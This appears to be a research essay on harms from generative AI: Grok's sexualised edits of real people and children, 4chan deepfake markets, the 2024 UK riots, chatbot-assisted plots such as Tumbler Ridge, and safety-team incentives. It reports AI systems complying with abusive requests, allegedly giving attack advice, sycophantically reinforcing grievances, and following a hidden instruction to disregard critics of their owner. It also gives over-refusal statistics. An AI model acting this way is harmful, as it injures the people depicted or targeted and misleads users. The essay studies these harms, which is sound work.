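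The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of about 23,000 among the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material. That may go too far, since the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image of a child is probably broader than the legal definition of abuse material in many countries. In one case, someone had Grok edit a girl's "before-school selfie" to show her in a bikini. That post was still online on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample.

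These pictures make poor trophies because getting one did not demonstrate skill. Grok generated them for anyone who asked, and the company's owner had just advertised the feature.

### What continued after the restrictions

Around 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. A few days later it said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could continue making such images in private.

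Fontana and colleagues collected their data between 19 February and 27 March 2026, so all the abuse they found happened despite these measures. They used ten research accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times. They then used an AI model to find conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. The model flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. Only one person checked the full set, because the team wanted to limit how many people had to see the material.

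How common the abuse seems depends on which conversations are counted. The 1,526 cases are about 3% of the 50,041 conversations with a generated image that the team could analyse, but only about 0.07% of the 2,039,067 conversations in the whole sample, most of which contained no image. If Grok was replying as often as it had the previous autumn, when another team counted about 13,000 replies an hour, even the lower rate would mean some 230 cases a day.

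It is hard for an outsider to tell whether the person in a photograph consented. In 57 of the cases, users presented themselves as the person in the photograph, and some may have been telling the truth. Excluding all 57 cases lowers the rate from 3.05% to 2.94%.

This 3% and the 41% or 65% from January rest on definitions too different to show whether the restrictions removed most of the problem. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. The number of public images did fall sharply. At the height of the surge, Grok was posting about 490,000 a day. In the later sample, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image, which would be about 8,000 a day at the autumn rate of replies. How much of the activity moved to the private app is unknown.

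Most of the people depicted (80.9%) were feminine-presenting, and 85.9% of the conversations targeted one person. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to classify the targets' roles. It labelled 22.7% of them private individuals, slightly fewer than celebrities or content creators. That figure is unreliable because the model identified roles correctly only 52% of the time. It often confused private individuals with content creators, a distinction human reviewers also found difficult. The researchers think the true share of private individuals is probably higher, but the model could have made mistakes in both directions.

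The 1,526 cases in the sample came from 839 accounts, and nine of those accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each in five weeks. These figures exclude any cases outside the sample. Closing the nine accounts would have prevented a disproportionate share of the abuse, at least until their owners opened new ones.

The requests were often less blatant than "remove her clothes". About 60% asked for more revealing clothing, 42% asked Grok to remove clothing or otherwise increase nudity, and most combined several kinds of change. A request to alter a dress can look innocent to someone who hasn't seen the photograph and the result.

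### The official response

Regulators reacted within weeks but have been slow to reach conclusions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the UK regulator opened its case on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February Ofcom decided that xAI, which makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has yet to announce a finding.

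On 26 January, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X properly considered the risks of adding Grok to the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. The Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI systems that generate such imagery began to apply.

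Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that both attorneys general also blame X for circulating Grok's non-consensual sexual images to millions of people.

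The company, now called SpaceXSI, told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Musk had also blamed users for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. Blaming users does not explain the January cases well, because those users were taking up a feature that Musk had just promoted to the whole network. It explains the later cases somewhat better, because X had officially forbidden such edits by then.

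Grok continued to make and host sexualised images of people after such images were forbidden. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok made them even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website in June.

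### What the abuse does to people

The best evidence on victims' experience comes from research on image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes sharing real intimate photographs. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people. The participants described harm well beyond the first shock, including isolation, a rupture in their social lives, and what the researchers call "existential threat".

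That study predates modern image generators, and a fake may differ from a stolen photograph. The victim can say that a fake is not her, but she cannot protect herself by never taking such a picture, because a fake can be made from any ordinary photograph. Interviews with the people Grok's users targeted would help show how much these differences matter.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) summarises other research reporting that victims suffered extortion, harassment and stalking. Offenders often publish a victim's identifying details with the image, which makes it easier for strangers to find her.

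Getting a picture removed can be an ordeal too. Victims in research by Qiwei and colleagues found platforms' reporting processes opaque, hostile and ineffective. When the same researchers tested X in 2024, it quickly removed images they reported for breach of copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as non-consensual nudity.

X has since come under stricter rules. The United States and the UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The EU has no fixed deadline.

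### Requests and providers on 4chan

A woman will probably find out if Grok posts an undressed image of her beneath her own post, but she may never know if a colleague posts her photograph on 4chan to request a fake. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the fakes on the site's Adult Requests board depicted people who were not celebrities, and that these fakes rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared, while fakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads.

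Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests in their 41-day sample, three-quarters of them about people who were not celebrities. In a separate sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, which suggests they were motivated by private desire, resentment or curiosity much more than by politics.

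Most requests for sexual fakes go unanswered. Cui and colleagues found answers to 22.6% of the requests, while *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan, found answers to only 3.7% of 26,523 requests. The gap is too large to be chance, but differences in how the studies matched answers to requests could explain much of it. Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if software found the same face in any sexual fake in the thread, which may include fakes posted for other reasons. They think their figure is too low because the software misses unclear faces. By either figure, counting every request as a finished fake would exaggerate the total, but even an unanswered request exposes a woman's photograph to strangers who want to abuse it.

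A small group of providers has a lot of influence. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular providers who kept the same name and together posted about a fifth of all the fakes. The busiest posted 780, and requests peaked whenever this person opened a new thread. Some providers seemed to want recognition, while others used free samples to attract paying customers.

Several providers set conditions that made the abuse worse. One accepted only requests that targeted Asian private individuals. Others asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, and said that more information would make an answer more likely. Requesters who complied gave strangers the details they would need to contact her.

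### Whether a new law reduced the activity

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one and looked for an effect on 4chan's Adult Requests board and two other, unnamed forums.

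They needed an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For each forum, they took its other pornographic sections and found a weighted mix whose activity had closely followed that of the deepfake section before the two events. They then assumed that the two would have continued to move together. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect:

estimated effect = actual posts in the deepfake section − posts predicted from the other sections

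The activity did not fall. The Adult Requests board, which averaged about 10,300 posts a week, received about 3,300 more a week than predicted. One of the unnamed forums gained about 740 posts a week in its deepfake section. The other gained about 100 a week in its AI section but showed no clear change in two related sections.

These results are weaker evidence against the law than they may appear. MrDeepfakes users may have moved to other sites when it closed, so activity could have risen on three surviving forums even if it fell overall. On one forum, the rise began in March, before either event. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days in April. The test for 4chan used only nine other boards for comparison, so even the most extreme possible result had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck.

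The study's data end in September 2025, before the duty to remove images began to apply to platforms on 19 May 2026. The study therefore shows that passing a law and losing one large site did not scare these forums' users away. It is not yet known whether enforcement would.

### Threats, false claims and intimidation

Chatbots can be used for sexual abuse through text alone. In July 2025, around the time of Grok's antisemitic posts, users asked it for graphic descriptions of the rape of Will Stancil, an American political commentator, and it produced them. Jezebel's *Grok's Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* mentions the case in a sentence and does not identify the users. Such a text can be a trophy because it shows that Musk's chatbot will write it. It can also be a threat to the man it names, because he cannot know which of the people enjoying it might intend to carry it out.

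Grok can also defame people by mistake, as it did when it misidentified the woman in the screenshot at the start of its antisemitic posts.

Intimidation of a whole group is harder to establish. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women. They report that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography", but only eight members, all women, appeared in sexual fakes that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that set a biography or portrait beside a link to a tool for making fakes. Many of the remaining results were old search entries whose content may have disappeared or never existed.

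A page inviting strangers to undress a politician is menacing even if nobody does so. A woman considering a political career could reasonably take such pages into account, but the audit did not examine whether any of the members had seen them or changed their behavior in response.

Plenty of evidence, including CyberWell's collection, shows that AI material threatening Jews, Muslims and other targets of extremist propaganda exists, but there is much less evidence of how it affects them. The two experiments that linked hateful material to depressive symptoms were not about AI outputs, and most Jews who feel less safe online have many other reasons to feel that way. A useful survey would ask people which posts they had seen, whether they knew or cared that AI had made them, and whether they had then posted less, hidden their identity or avoided a public event.

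### How much of this comes from extremists

Most of these data do not show whether the people making the requests were extremists. Fontana and colleagues did not classify users by ideology, and the CCDH and the New York Times reporters analysed pictures rather than users. Extremist communities are much too small to be the likely source of most of the January surge, which followed a post by one of the most famous people in the world.

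AI Forensics found illegal Nazi and Islamic State material among the Grok images it examined. Weak safeguards evidently allowed both kinds of abuse, but different users may have been responsible for each.

The Adult Requests board is on the same site as /pol/, and users of both boards post anonymously and praise skilled makers. This shared culture does not prove that they share politics. Similarly, the participants in the 4chan contest that apparently produced the Taylor Swift fakes had no evident political aim. Making a misogynist request does not make someone a member of a misogynist movement, although the distinction may not matter to the woman depicted.

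A link to the far right is plausible in the Stancil case, because neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok that same week and he was a political target. Confirming it would require knowing who sent the requests.

The link to extremist communities is strongest where researchers found the material inside a community they were already watching, as with the 4chan poster that mocked a former hostage and the Edgesphere clips that ridiculed murder victims. Known examples of this kind are far fewer than the bikini pictures from a single hour in January. Because the women and girls in the Edgesphere clips are dead, the people those clips can still hurt are their families.

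## Riots and attacks: what the case files show

No published case shows that a shared AI output caused a riot or an attack. The closest candidate is the UK riots of summer 2024, because an AI image of a Muslim man with a knife appeared on X before the first riot. In the best-known cases since then, the attacker had talked to a chatbot in private, which is different from posting its output on a board.

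### The UK riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, an attacker stabbed three girls to death in Southport, north-west England. The next day, people rioted outside a mosque in the town. North, writing for the campaign group Hope not Hate, describes the violent far-right demonstrations that followed across England and Northern Ireland, nine of which became full riots.

Less than three hours after the stabbings, an X account that became a major source of misinformation about them posted an AI-generated picture. It showed bearded men in traditional Muslim dress outside parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union flag T-shirt. Quinn and Milmo (2024), in *Far right: How bots and AI are fuelling resurgence*, reported that the post had been viewed 900,000 times by that Friday. AI-generated songs also circulated around the time of the riots, but there is little evidence of who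 heard them or when.

A picture can circulate during a riot without contributing to it. Showing that this one contributed would require finding rioters who saw it and some reason to think they would otherwise have stayed at home. It could have contributed, since it appeared the day before the riot at the mosque. But the murders came before both, and would have produced anger and opportunistic posts even without image generators. People could also see the picture anywhere in the country, so it cannot explain why some demonstrations became riots and others did not.

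False rumours had a much bigger audience. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Far right flexes its muscles in UK riots*, posts speculating that the attacker was a foreigner, migrant, Muslim or refugee had 27 million views, 30 times as many as the picture. This exaggerates the difference because it compares many posts with one. Still, the rumours gave people someone to blame for these particular murders, while the picture only illustrated a fear that many of its viewers presumably already had.

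### Strong claims and thinner evidence

Some researchers give AI a large role. A video from the London School of Economics, LSE (2025), says that false visuals "ignited real-world violence". Buarque (2025), in *The Weaponisation of AI*, writes that AI played a key role in the riots. But Buarque uses "AI" broadly, referring largely to recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts appear in a person's feed. Buarque argues that these algorithms spread fake news and mobilised hundreds of people. They would have worked in much the same way without AI-generated images.

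The figures behind such claims mostly measure how widely posts spread. Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred, summarises evidence that LSE researchers gave to a parliamentary committee. The researchers analysed 622 posts from prominent far-right sources and found that pictures of racist conspiracy theories got about 30% more amplification than other content. That advantage matters to a propagandist, but it does not show that anyone who saw the pictures joined a mob. The accounts may also have saved pictures for their most provocative claims, which would have spread well anyway. *The X factor* (Buarque, 2026) draws on posts from two X accounts, so it cannot show what their readers did next.

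The evidence to Parliament was more cautious than the video. It attributed the mobilisation to a mix of extremist content, fake news and conspiracy theories, which seems about right.

The police inspectorate found no conclusive evidence that any specific group had planned and coordinated the riots, according to Police Professional's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*. In the Bing threads of 2023, by contrast, 4chan users had written down their aims and methods. The inspectorate's finding does not rule out an effect from the pictures, because people can influence one another without a plan.

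### What the courts had to decide

One prosecution probably involved the AI picture. On or about 31 July, a 51-year-old man in Cumbria reposted three captioned images. He told police that he had been following the herd, and that he deleted the posts and apologised after seeing the comments. A court jailed him for eight weeks for sending a grossly offensive message (CPS, *Man jailed for offensive social media posts in wake of recent disorder*, 2024). Times and Star, a local newspaper, described the third image as showing Asian-looking men holding knives outside parliament and a crying white child in a Union flag T-shirt. That sounds like the 29 July picture, or a version of it with a new caption, but the only evidence is that the two descriptions match.

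If it was the same picture, it spread from a large X account to an ordinary user within about two days. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) said the images "risked worsening community tensions". It did not say they had caused any disorder, and by then the Southport riot had already happened.

Prosecutors also brought cases over written posts. The first person jailed for stirring up racial hatred online during the disorder had used Facebook to call for an attack on a Leeds hotel that housed asylum seekers, according to the CPS's *Man jailed for posting online during public disorder*. People threw stones at the hotel that weekend and broke at least one window. There was no evidence that the man had been there, and prosecutors did not need to prove that the stone-throwers had read his comments.

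These cases reveal so little about influence because a court can take account of the risk, the intent and the size of the audience without identifying any reader who rioted. In *R v Tyler Kay Sentencing remarks* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024), the charge depended on whether what the defendant had published was likely to lead to racial hatred, and the judge placed his posts in the context of the violence spreading across the country. In another case, the judge noted that a post had been widely read (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024).

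### Twelve plots involving chatbots

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The paper counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from chatbots. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Little about that case is public, but police said the suspect allegedly used AI in the potential planning.

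Attackers in such cases mostly use chatbots for preparation. The German broadcaster DW quotes experts who saw a notable rise during 2025 in extremists using AI to plan, research and prepare attacks, after several years in which groups such as Islamic State had used it mainly for propaganda. It is less certain that the chatbots made much difference. An earlier GNET article found no public case in which generative AI had given anyone an ability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. According to the article, it is also doubtful whether at least two of the three cases it discussed counted as terrorism.

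ICCT's count covers only the use of AI to prepare attacks, so it cannot show how often AI memes or trophies contribute to them. The researchers acknowledge that many militants and sympathisers use AI for propaganda, but they did not study it. Someone who watched hundreds of AI videos of dancing killers and then planned an attack without consulting a chatbot would not be among the twelve.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to GNET, he had reportedly used ChatGPT in his planning. He emailed a manifesto to a newspaper just before the attack and filmed the attack, and the footage later spread online. This fits the theory that some attackers hope for recognition, but the text and video he meant for an audience were his own, not a chatbot's output.

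### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning". The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had considered alerting the authorities. The company contacted the Royal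 Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shootings.

The attacker had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since relaxed its criteria for reporting users, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the first account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. According to DW, the premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

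In September the province sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That depends on what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the attack, which nobody can know.

The content of her conversations with the chatbot is less well established. In late September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the allegation that ChatGPT gave her tactical advice about mass killing, including through the second account. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further article in November, which alleged that the chatbot had helped her with weapons accessories and joined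 in violent fantasies for months before the attack. If the extracts are genuine, ChatGPT actively helped her as well as failing to raise an alarm.

She also left a long public record online. ADL's *Tumbler Ridge Shooter Had Interest in Gore and Guns* linked her to an account on a forum for videos of real deaths, where users glorify mass shooters. Her first comment there was on a collection of footage from earlier shootings. Two months before the attack, she viewed the profile of a user who had carried out a school shooting in 2024. Roblox confirmed in 404 Media's *Tumbler Ridge Shooter Created Mall Shooting Simulator in Roblox* that she had also made a game on its platform in which players could act out a mall shooting. *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'* (Herberhold, 2026) examines the case as an example of the digital pathways found in the True Crime Community.

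ADL's account includes real footage, comments and photographs of guns, but no AI pictures. The attacker seems to have been fascinated by earlier killers but to have shown no public interest in AI pictures of them, which is some evidence against the theory that such pictures motivate attacks. However, this is one case, and ADL called its research preliminary.

People made AI images in response to the attack, but there is no sign that AI images led to it. Riedman, who writes a newsletter on education and security, warned that dozens of AI-generated photographs shared as pictures of the attacker showed somebody else.

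### Conversation without an audience

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* describes a different way AI might contribute to violence. Dukić and colleagues define a closed loop as a long, private exchange between one person and a chatbot, in which a grievance can grow without anyone interrupting or disagreeing. People on a chan board tease, argue and compete, and occasionally somebody objects, but a private chat has nobody else to object, and many chatbots tend to please users by agreeing with them. GNET quotes a similar worry from Britain's reviewer of terrorism law, who said the popularity of sex chatbots is a warning about what terrorist chatbots could do.

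The researchers' tests give the idea some support. Once a chatbot adopted a way of responding, it usually kept to it, so one that began by sympathising with a grievance seldom went on to challenge it. Replies were also about as risky when simulated users talked of acting on their beliefs as when they were only curious. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was the only one that consistently calmed conversations. But analysts played all the users, so although the tests show how chatbots would reply to a person drifting towards violence, they don't show that the replies caused any real person to do so.

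The closed loop also lacks an audience that could grant status, which other theories treat as important. If the pursuit of status moves people from opinion to action, a private conversation should produce more believers than attackers. But a lonely person might still plan an attack in private for an audience that will hear about it later.

In a personal newsletter, Ingram describes what may be a purer example of a closed loop. A man turned up armed in a car park because of beliefs that, in Ingram's account, did not exist anywhere until a Google chatbot produced them. The man had no recruiter, forum or manifesto. But the newsletter is commentary, and only the full conversations and the man's medical history would show how much of the belief came from the chatbot.

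### What each route would leave behind

The records should differ depending on whether a case involves private conversation with a chatbot, shared outputs, or someone who had already decided to attack and used a chatbot only for practical help.

| Role of AI | Evidence it should leave | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outputs helped to radicalise the attacker | AI images saved or reposted before any interest in violence; a manifesto that mentions them or hopes for them | Anyone watching the forum, and police with the attacker's phone |
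| Private conversation helped to radicalise the attacker | Violent or extremist ideas that appear in the chats before they appear anywhere else | The chatbot's operator, and anyone who obtains its logs |
| The attacker used a chatbot as a tool | Practical questions that begin after the decision to attack | The chatbot's operator, and anyone who obtains its logs |

Dates matter most here, but in the Tumbler Ridge case they don't show whether the attacker's violent conversations with the chatbot came before her interest in violent material online. OpenAI banned her first account in June 2025, and the earliest dated forum post that ADL quotes is from August. In that post she called violent videos "addictive" and said she had tried to keep away from them before, so she had evidently been watching them for some time. CBS News reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced her online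 accounts back to 2019, when she was about 12, and found a photograph of a gun from 2021. Without the dates of her earliest violent chats, nobody outside OpenAI and the investigation can tell whether the chatbot introduced ideas, reinforced them or only answered questions.

The logs are hard to get. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The RCMP says every company it has approached has complied with its requests, so investigators may know much more than they have made public.

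Public material is easier to find, so the lack of a clear case involving AI memes is some evidence that they are not a common and important cause of attacks. Journalists and researchers search an attacker's accounts within hours, and they would surely report a folder of AI pictures celebrating earlier killers. A weaker effect, or one that depends on pictures people look at but never save, could easily go unnoticed.

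### Why the files cannot settle the question

Twelve plots are too few to rule much out. If somebody checked all twelve and found no AI memes, the true share of chatbot-involved plots with AI memes could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level, even if the twelve were a random sample of such plots.

These cases are not a random sample, because a plot is counted only if somebody finds out that the plotter used AI and says so publicly. Police and reporters have good reason to mention a chatbot, because it is new and alarming. Prosecutors can also use a log of questions to prove that someone was preparing an attack, while a collection of tasteless videos usually proves much less. The cases therefore probably overstate the importance of chatbots compared with memes. Attackers who die are never tried, so no court tests the evidence about them. Researchers can interview people who are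 never charged. ICCT cites a Cambridge University project in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots "a lot".

Like trophies, published chat logs show only what someone chose to share. The Tumbler Ridge extracts may be accurate but unrepresentative, since they don't show how often ChatGPT refused or tried to calm the attacker down. Early reports also contain mistakes. The ADL first attributed an X account to the attacker, then withdrew the claim two days after the shootings.

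The case files also lack a comparison group. O'Leary's letter says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, so it is hardly surprising that an 18-year-old attacker was one of them. The same goes for memes. In an invented example, a forum has 10,000 users, five of whom become attackers, and four of those five had saved AI videos of killers. If 8,000 of the 10,000 users had saved such videos, the attackers were no more likely than other users to have done so. If only 2,000 had, those users would have been 16 times as likely as the others to attack, which would be worth investigating. Even then, a fascination with killers might explain both the saved videos and the violence.

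A comparison group would not fully solve the problem, because many attackers have consumed nearly everything their community produces. The Tumbler Ridge attacker watched real killings, admired footage of earlier shootings, posted pictures of guns, built a shooting game and talked to a chatbot. The New York Times' *Canada school shooter had history of mental breakdowns and online violent extremism* reports that the attacker also had a history of mental health crises. When so many possible causes overlap in one person over the same months, more detail about that person cannot show which of them mattered.

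Researchers could do better by starting from a list of attacks that weren't selected for AI involvement, such as ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026). Nihilistic attackers were responsible for at least 73% of the incidents it describes as aiming for maximum harm, so it should include people from the communities that make AI videos of killers. For each case, researchers could record whether the attacker had saved or shared AI outputs and when any chatbot use began, then look for the same things among people who used the same forums and never hurt anyone. They would need access to phones and chat logs, which police and companies rarely give to outsiders.

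## Safety teams: what company records show about their incentives

An offensive screenshot usually shows which company's model produced the output, and journalists can question that company the same day. When a chatbot encourages someone's violent plans in private, usually only the company can find out. Safety teams may therefore work hardest on outputs that embarrass their employer and neglect harms the public doesn't see. Company records and staff accounts partly support this concern, but they also describe considerable work on private harms, and one company that did little for half a year after a very public embarrassment.

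### What has made companies act

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, forbids users to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", according to the rule reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The rule covers both private conversations and public posts. But a company can act only on breaches it knows about, and outsiders find many of these.

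In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer told users that the company had removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out, and Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that the system was working as it should. That July, xAI again looked for faulty instructions only after Grok's antisemitic posts had gone viral. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account only after the shootings, though its staff had reviewed the account eight months earlier.

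Microsoft blocked keywords within hours once the Taylor Swift fakes became a big story, whereas the antisemitic Bing threads were still active five weeks after the company promised new filters. Publicity probably explains some of the difference, but a singer's name is also much easier to block than antisemitism.

The fullest staff accounts concern xAI and X. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in The Washington Post, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onwards, someone who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" a person, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views.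 The company nevertheless gave image editing to everyone on X in December, and restricted it only in January, after the surge of sexualised images.

The embarrassment of the June post did not prompt enough safety work at xAI, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe pressures in the opposite direction. Musk championed "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three members, while rivals' teams had dozens. The scandal may also have helped the business, since average daily downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Nobody knows how many of the extra downloads the scandal caused, but a company that gains users during a scandal has less reason to worry about another one.

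Petrova, summarising interviews by The Verge, quotes one former employee as saying "Safety is a dead org at xAI" and another as saying that to Musk "safety means censorship, in a sense". OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI fired. Kim attributes the firing to having raised safety concerns, including that Grok could foster discrimination and make weapons easier to get. People who left a company unhappily may exaggerate, and a lawsuit gives only one side, but these accounts are consistent with each other and with Grok's later behaviour.

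Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes the January restrictions to widespread criticism. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X said it would stop people creating such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and American users could still make them in Grok's own app afterwards. The law evidently mattered too, since a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the restrictions to certain countries. xAI also began advertising more safety jobs once regulators were investigating.

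Anthropic's records fit the worry less well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, is more than 200 pages long. About 45 pages cover hacking and potentially catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, although someone who gets help with a pathogen is unlikely to post a screenshot of it. Another 18 cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias, with violent extremism as one topic among them. In September 2026 the company disclosed a weapons-development cell, a case that GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Artificial Intelligence’* connects with the Houthis and with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The public record shows no viral post that forced this disclosure.

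Page counts measure what a company publishes, which may differ from how it uses its staff. Some of this work is also done to meet legal requirements, since Anthropic uses its risk framework to comply with California's rules for advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. A company that publishes detailed test results may well be unusual. Together, the records of xAI and Anthropic suggest that embarrassment is one of several influences, and that regulation, commercial aims and leaders' views can each outweigh it.

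### How little one trophy reveals

If a model produces an offensive output once in every 10,000 hostile attempts, a chan board that makes 50,000 attempts will get five on average. If the attempts are independent, the board has about a 99% chance of getting at least one, and would still have a 39% chance if the model produced such outputs a tenth as often.

| Failure rate per hostile attempt | Expected trophies from 50,000 attempts | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
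|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% | Practically zero |

A manager who judges a safety team by whether any screenshot appears would often miss a tenfold improvement. Suppose a community makes 50,000 attempts, and an outsider thinks the model is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 attempts or once in 100,000. Seeing a screenshot should raise the outsider's probability for the worse rate from 50% to only about 72%. Seeing none would be much stronger evidence, because that result is about 90 times as likely at the lower failure rate. But outsiders rarely know how many attempts a community has made, and they can easily mistake five posts of the same picture for five failures.

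Ordinary users see a different failure rate because most of them never try to get a racist reply. A model that fails under attack might almost never fail for them. But a model can also fail without being provoked, as when Grok made its remark about a Jewish surname in answer to a neutral question. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) cites Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, who considered it "less interesting" that people can trick a chatbot into terrible statements. He thought the bigger question was whether users had prodded Grok into its rants or its own instructions were flawed. A safety team could likewise first sort collected outputs by how much prodding each one took.

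A quick response is more valuable than it appears in the table because real attempts aren't independent. Once somebody posts a method that works, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may jump from one in 10,000 attempts to nearly every attempt. Fixing that weakness the same afternoon could prevent hundreds of offensive outputs.

### The cost of refusing too much

The easiest way to prevent embarrassing answers is to have the model refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request. The result is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they look like harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic requests that get an unsafe answer. These are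 their results for five of the smaller models on one set of test questions:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Models that refused more harmless requests did not reliably give fewer unsafe answers to toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two columns was −0.03. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave an unsafe answer to more than a tenth of the toxic ones, while Qwen did well on both. The unsafe-answer rates in the second column are less certain than the over-refusal rates in the first. Two other language models graded the answers, and their grades matched closely on over-refusal but much less on harmfulness.

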